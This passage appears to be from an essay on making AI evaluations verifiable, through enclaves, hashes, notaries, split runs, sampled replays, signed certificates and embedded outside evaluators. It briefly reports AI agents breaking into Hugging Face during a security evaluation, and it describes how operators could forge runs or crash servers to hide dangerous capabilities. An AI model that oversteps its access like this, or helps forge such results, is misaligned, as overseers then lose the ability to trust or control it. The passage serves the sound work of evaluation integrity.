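Getting better evidence of effort and honesty usually requires monitoring testers more closely. Hong and colleagues' software logged which applications participants used and how long each window was active. Red-teamers might object to monitoring more strongly than other testers, because their transcripts contain the methods that win prizes and may also contain dangerous answers that nobody should publish.

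Hashes ease part of this conflict. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes keeping messages and human approvals in private storage and depositing only their hashes with an outside service. A short message such as "approved" should be hashed together with a random number, or anyone could guess the text and check the guess against the hash. Like other hashed records, the deposit can't show that the original recording was authentic. A tester who distrusts the developer will also want an auditor to store the messages.

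An enclave could hide the prompts from the developer during the test. Trask and colleagues' evaluation of Gemini already protected a fixed set of prompts this way. For live testers, the model, the filters and an automatic grader would run inside the enclave. Testers would encrypt their messages for the enclave, as the auditor does with the test data in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol. The enclave would encrypt the transcript for the auditor and give the developer only the number of findings. The tester, or an expert the tester trusts, would have to inspect the attested code to check that it keeps no other copy of the transcript. The length and timing of messages might still reveal something about the tester's method, and large models face the same hardware limits as before.

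Developers have good reasons to resist this. They run bounties largely to find and fix flaws, which they can't do from a count. They also watch for misuse, and someone who registers as a tester may want the forbidden answer. The bounty's organisers reduced that danger by choosing questions whose answers weren't hazardous. To help developers fix flaws, the auditor could give them each successful prompt once the test has ended and the tester has been paid. The auditor could keep the unsuccessful prompts, which make up nearly all the evidence behind a negative result.

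## Who vouches for the parts that no proof covers?

If an auditor recruits the red-teamers and stores their messages, it is harder for the developer to cheat, but the Verifier then has to trust the auditor. Every kind of evaluation requires the Verifier to make some assumption like this, even if the Operator uses all the methods described so far.

| Evaluation | What a certificate can cover | Main assumption left | Whom it concerns | If the assumption is false |
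|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | A model with this weights hash gave these answers and earned this score | The developer hadn't seen the questions | Whoever wrote and stored the questions | The score measures memory |
| Closed simulator | Every step of the model, the environment and the grader | Nobody extracted the enclave's signing keys | The hardware vendor and anyone with physical access to the machine | The Operator can sign a run that never took place |
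| Outside services | The named server sent these replies | The notary isn't working with the Operator | The notary | The Operator can insert any reply |
| Live web | This page contained this text at this time | Nobody planted help on the page | The site's owners and everyone who can edit it | The agent passes with a hint, and every signature is genuine |
| Human testers | The model, the transcripts and the scoring rules | The testers were skilled, tried hard and worked alone | The organisation that hired and supervised them | Finding no flaw means little |

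Many tests rely on several of these assumptions at once. The shop test with a live documentation page depends on the hardware keys, the notary and the people who edit the page, and one false assumption can be enough to spoil the result. The Operator can reduce this dependence by handing part of the work to someone else. Anyone who wants to cheat then needs an accomplice, who will differ from one arrangement to another.

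### Dividing the run between two parties

An independent evaluator can run the environment on its own machines while the developer runs the model. In the shop test, the evaluator would hold the repository, the simulated customer and the test script, and would fetch the web pages itself. At each step, the developer sends the agent's action and the evaluator returns the observation. Each side signs what it sends, together with a hash of all the earlier messages. Neither side has the other's key, so the developer can't forge a timeout and the evaluator can't invent an action. The environment doesn't have to run in an enclave, and the developer doesn't have to share the model's weights.

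Outside teams already do part of this work. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had run its own safety tests on the other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Competitors have little reason to flatter each other, but both benefit if the public thinks the industry is safe.

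Signed messages don't show which weights produced an action. The developer could have a stronger model or an engineer produce the actions instead, so it still has to prove the model's steps or run the model in an enclave. The developer also sees each task as it arrives, so the evaluator can't reuse those tasks in a later secret test.

The developer and the evaluator need a rule for missing messages. In a test of whether an agent can break into a computer, a developer that wants a low score could let its server crash just as the agent finds the weakness. If the evaluator counts the crash as a failed task, the developer gains. It would be better to void the run, start again with a new task, and publish the number of void runs.

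If the developer and the evaluator collude, they can sign a run they invented. Even one employee of the evaluator could compromise the evaluation by sending the tasks to the developer a week early, and every signature would still be valid.

The two parties can also run the harness jointly. Each keeps its own copy, feeds it the signed messages and computes a hash of the model's next input. The run continues only if the hashes match. This is practical because a harness mostly joins pieces of text, so two unaltered copies give identical results. Alternatively, one copy can run in an enclave whose software both parties have approved.

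Joint operation stops either party from adding a hint between the tools and the model. It doesn't catch a false reply from a tool server, because both copies receive the same reply, so it adds little if the developer also runs the tools. A bug in the shared code would also go unnoticed. For example, the SWE-agent bug that dropped model replies containing several tool calls would have dropped them from both records. The developer can defeat joint operation by colluding with the evaluator, but to defeat the enclave it needs only someone who can extract the enclave's keys.

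### Several observers of one page

Three observers on different networks can open a live web page within seconds of the agent and sign a hash of what they received. They should compare only the part the agent used, such as the list of library versions, because an advertisement or a clock could make the full pages differ. The Verifier might accept the observation if at least two observers match the trace. This is simpler than asking three notaries for Web Proofs, since the observers take no part in the Operator's session.

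Under this rule, two dishonest observers can approve a forged page. Requiring all three to agree would make forgery harder, but then a single observer could block an honest run by reporting a difference. Observers who rent machines from the same cloud company may count as only one, because that company could tamper with all their machines. The website's owner can plant a hint without any observer's help by showing it to everyone.

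The method also works only for requests that anyone may repeat. For example, three observers can't each log in to a customer's account or each place the same one-time order.

### Repeating a sample of the runs

An evaluator can also check finished runs by repeating some of them. Suppose the Operator forged a share $f$ of the runs, the Verifier picks $n$ at random, and each repeat of a forged run exposes the forgery with probability $d$. The chance of catching at least one forgery is

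$$P = 1 - (1 - fd)^n.$$

If the Operator forged 5% of the runs and a repeat always exposes a forgery, 59 repeats give $1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$.

| Share of runs forged | How often a repeat exposes a forgery | Repeats for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Always | 9 |
| 5% | Always | 59 |
| 5% | Half the time | 119 |
| 2% | Always | 149 |
| 1% | Always | 299 |

Repeating a sample of runs catches large forgeries more reliably than small ones. An Operator who raises the agent's score from 40 to 70 out of 100 has to forge 30 runs, and nine repeats will probably include at least one of them. An Operator who wants a two-point lead over a competitor has to forge only two runs, and nine repeats will probably miss both.

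The formula assumes many more runs than repeats. In a test of 100 dangerous tasks, the Operator may need to hide only one successful break-in. Repeating $n$ runs chosen at random then has an $n$% chance of including the forged one, so the evaluator would have to repeat 95 runs for a 95% chance and might as well repeat all 100.

The Operator must commit to the records of all runs before anyone chooses the sample. A public random number generated afterwards can determine which runs are sampled. If whoever picks the sample tells the Operator in advance which runs it includes, the Operator can forge only the runs outside it, and repeating the sampled runs will show no mismatch. An evaluator who colludes with the Operator can also choose not to report a mismatch.

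A repeat reliably exposes a forgery only if the environment is closed, so that the evaluator can replay the agent's actions and compare the observations exactly. A live environment differs from one run to the next, and the evaluator can compare only pass rates. Suppose the Operator reports that the agent passed 60 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator's repeat gives 45. The difference, in standard errors, is

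$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.45}{\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}}} = \frac{0.15}{0.070} \approx 2.1.$$

If the true pass rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Something has probably changed, but fraud isn't the only possible cause. The library's maintainers may have deleted a useful paragraph from the documentation, or a company may have updated the model that plays the customer.

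Honest evaluators can get results this far apart even with the same tasks. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Both institutes used the same three models, scoring criteria and grading model, but each built its own harness and tools. On six tasks designed in Singapore, one model completed 35 of 60 runs correctly and safely in Singapore's version and 21 of 60 in Korea's. The gap was 2.6 standard errors, though neither institute had a reason to forge anything. That model had the most fully correct runs of the three in Singapore's version and the fewest in Korea's. This case was unusual, as the other five comparisons of this kind differed by less than five percentage points, but a Verifier who treated 2.1 standard errors as proof of fraud would have accused one of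 the institutes.

To separate drift from fraud, the evaluator could use a control, such as an open-weight model that the evaluator itself tested in the week of the original run. If the control's pass rate has also fallen by about 15 points, the environment has probably changed. Comparing four uncertain pass rates instead of two takes about twice as many tasks for the same precision. Small exaggerations are hard to find in either case, because a gap of five points reaches two standard errors only with about 800 tasks in each series.

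### A certificate for the shop test

A reader of the final score needs to know which of these arrangements the Operator used. Suppose the test contains 100 different faults in the shop's software. The Operator runs the environment in an enclave, proves the model's steps, and lets the agent open the live documentation page and the registry's list of versions. The certificate might look like this.

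| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent repaired 42 of 100 faults, with one run for each fault |
| Runs | 100 started, 100 finished, 0 void, 100 published |
| The proofs show | Each action is the output of the model with this weights hash for the recorded input |
| The enclave's hardware signs | Hashes of the repository, network rules, customer model and test script; every tool reply; the final files and the score |
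| The notary signs | The documentation page and the list of versions |
| The auditor signs | The identifier of each run, the complete record with its times, and the result of 59 random replays, with no mismatch |
| The Verifier has to assume | Nobody extracted the hardware's keys. The notary and the auditor didn't help the developer. Nobody planted help on the page. Customers get the same version of the model. |
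| Nobody checked | Whether the test script accepts wrong repairs. Whether the model saw these faults in training. Whether real customers behave like the simulated one. Whether the developer rehearsed the test without the recorder. |

The last two rows are the most useful to a sceptical reader. The auditor should fill them in, because the developer benefits from keeping them short and readers may take a missing entry to mean that someone checked and found nothing wrong.

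Naming the party who vouches for each piece of evidence lets Verifiers decide for themselves what to trust. A Verifier who distrusts the notary can see that only the page and the list of versions depend on it, then look up how many successful runs used them. If the agent opened either in 12 of its 42 successful runs, the other 30 are unaffected. The 59 replays support the claim that the Operator forged fewer than 5% of the container's results, but they don't test the web pages, because a replay reuses the recorded replies.

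Existing formats cover parts of such a certificate. Developers use the open framework in-toto to sign the steps of a software build, and it has a format for test results. A signed statement in this format identifies the tested item by its hash and gives the test configuration, an overall result of passed, warned or failed, and optional lists of individual tests. Keita and Homan object that in-toto ties released software to how it was built, but doesn't tie a number such as an accuracy score to the computation behind it. However, the framework allows new types of statement, so the certificate could use the same signed envelope with fields for the score, the number of runs and the assumptions.

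RFC 9334, which the internet standards body IETF published in 2023, describes an architecture for remote attestation. It defines roles and leaves the file format to other standards. An attester, here the enclave, produces evidence about its own state. A verifier compares this evidence with the chip maker's statements about its hardware and with reference values, which the test's author could supply as a list of expected hashes. The verifier passes a result to the relying party, who acts on it. In the shop test, an auditor could be the verifier and a customer the relying party, so the customer wouldn't have to compare any hashes. The architecture is well suited to the hardware's row in the certificate, but it has no role for the people who recruit testers or judge whether a test is any good.

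The records from Keita and Homan's own tool, K-Veritas, come closer to the certificate in one respect, because they include the number of runs. An October 2026 record of training a small language model lists one run that the researcher kept and none that failed or stopped early. It also lists 50 data files that the researcher withheld, though the signature still covers their hashes. For companies that don't want to disclose details of their systems, Keita and Homan propose a minimal version with only the final results, times, software versions and random seeds. This version would omit nearly everything a Verifier needs to judge an agent evaluation.

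### Would a trusted evaluator be enough?

A sceptic could say that the Verifier still has to trust people and companies despite all these safeguards, and that it would be simpler to trust one good evaluator and let it watch. An evaluator who works inside the company can also see things that no certificate covers, such as abandoned runs, rehearsals and doubts among the staff, and can change a badly designed test. Published audits have found many faulty tests, while forged observations are still mostly a theoretical worry, so an evaluator's judgement may be worth more than additional signatures.

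Anthropic and OpenAI began trying this in late 2026. Both had pledged in September to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, started with such access in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need its approval to publish.

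In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms are narrower than the September pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation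 exist yet, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same point.

These terms show why attestation is still needed when the evaluator is trusted. An evaluator depends on the material it receives. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines one of Anthropic's risk reports, drew on evidence that included unredacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have made an honest mistake in any of these. Signed records of the underlying evaluations would have let METR check some of the answers itself.

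Signed records would also help when investigators have little time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to Mother Jones, the outside investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, although they considered these agents much less reliable than human researchers. A complete signed record would let another team repeat the analysis later.

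A weights hash would be useful even to an evaluator who trusts the developer completely. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is reasonable for a dangerous flaw, but by the time the report appears, the model on sale may differ from the one the assessors tested. With the hash, readers could identify which version each finding concerns.

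Evaluators have weaknesses of their own. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will carry out some of the evaluations. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A corrupt employee or a successful attack could falsify the whole result if the evaluator's word is the only evidence, but the model's proofs and the hardware's signatures limit the damage if the evaluator signs only part of a certificate.

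Attestation is therefore most useful as a tool that gives the evaluator more time to judge whether the test was sound and what the developer left out.

### Does anyone ask for attested runs?

The reported terms of the two companies' programmes cover access, interviews, redactions and publication, but don't require attested runs. OpenAI's programme uses the word "attestation" for the company's formal confirmation of something Apollo has learned from conversations with employees. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish such information unless OpenAI confirms it this way or Apollo can establish it independently. This kind of attestation is the company's own statement about itself, which is the kind of evidence that a signed run is meant to replace. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may say so.

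The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is less specific. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and an evaluator who wants signed runs has to negotiate for them.

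Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A legal duty would give auditors a stronger position than a voluntary pledge does, but requiring an audit doesn't by itself require developers to attest evaluation runs. An annual auditor will often examine runs that ended months earlier, and by then an enclave or a notary can no longer sign them. An auditor who wants to rely on signed records in 2028 would have to agree with the developer on what to record before the evaluations begin.
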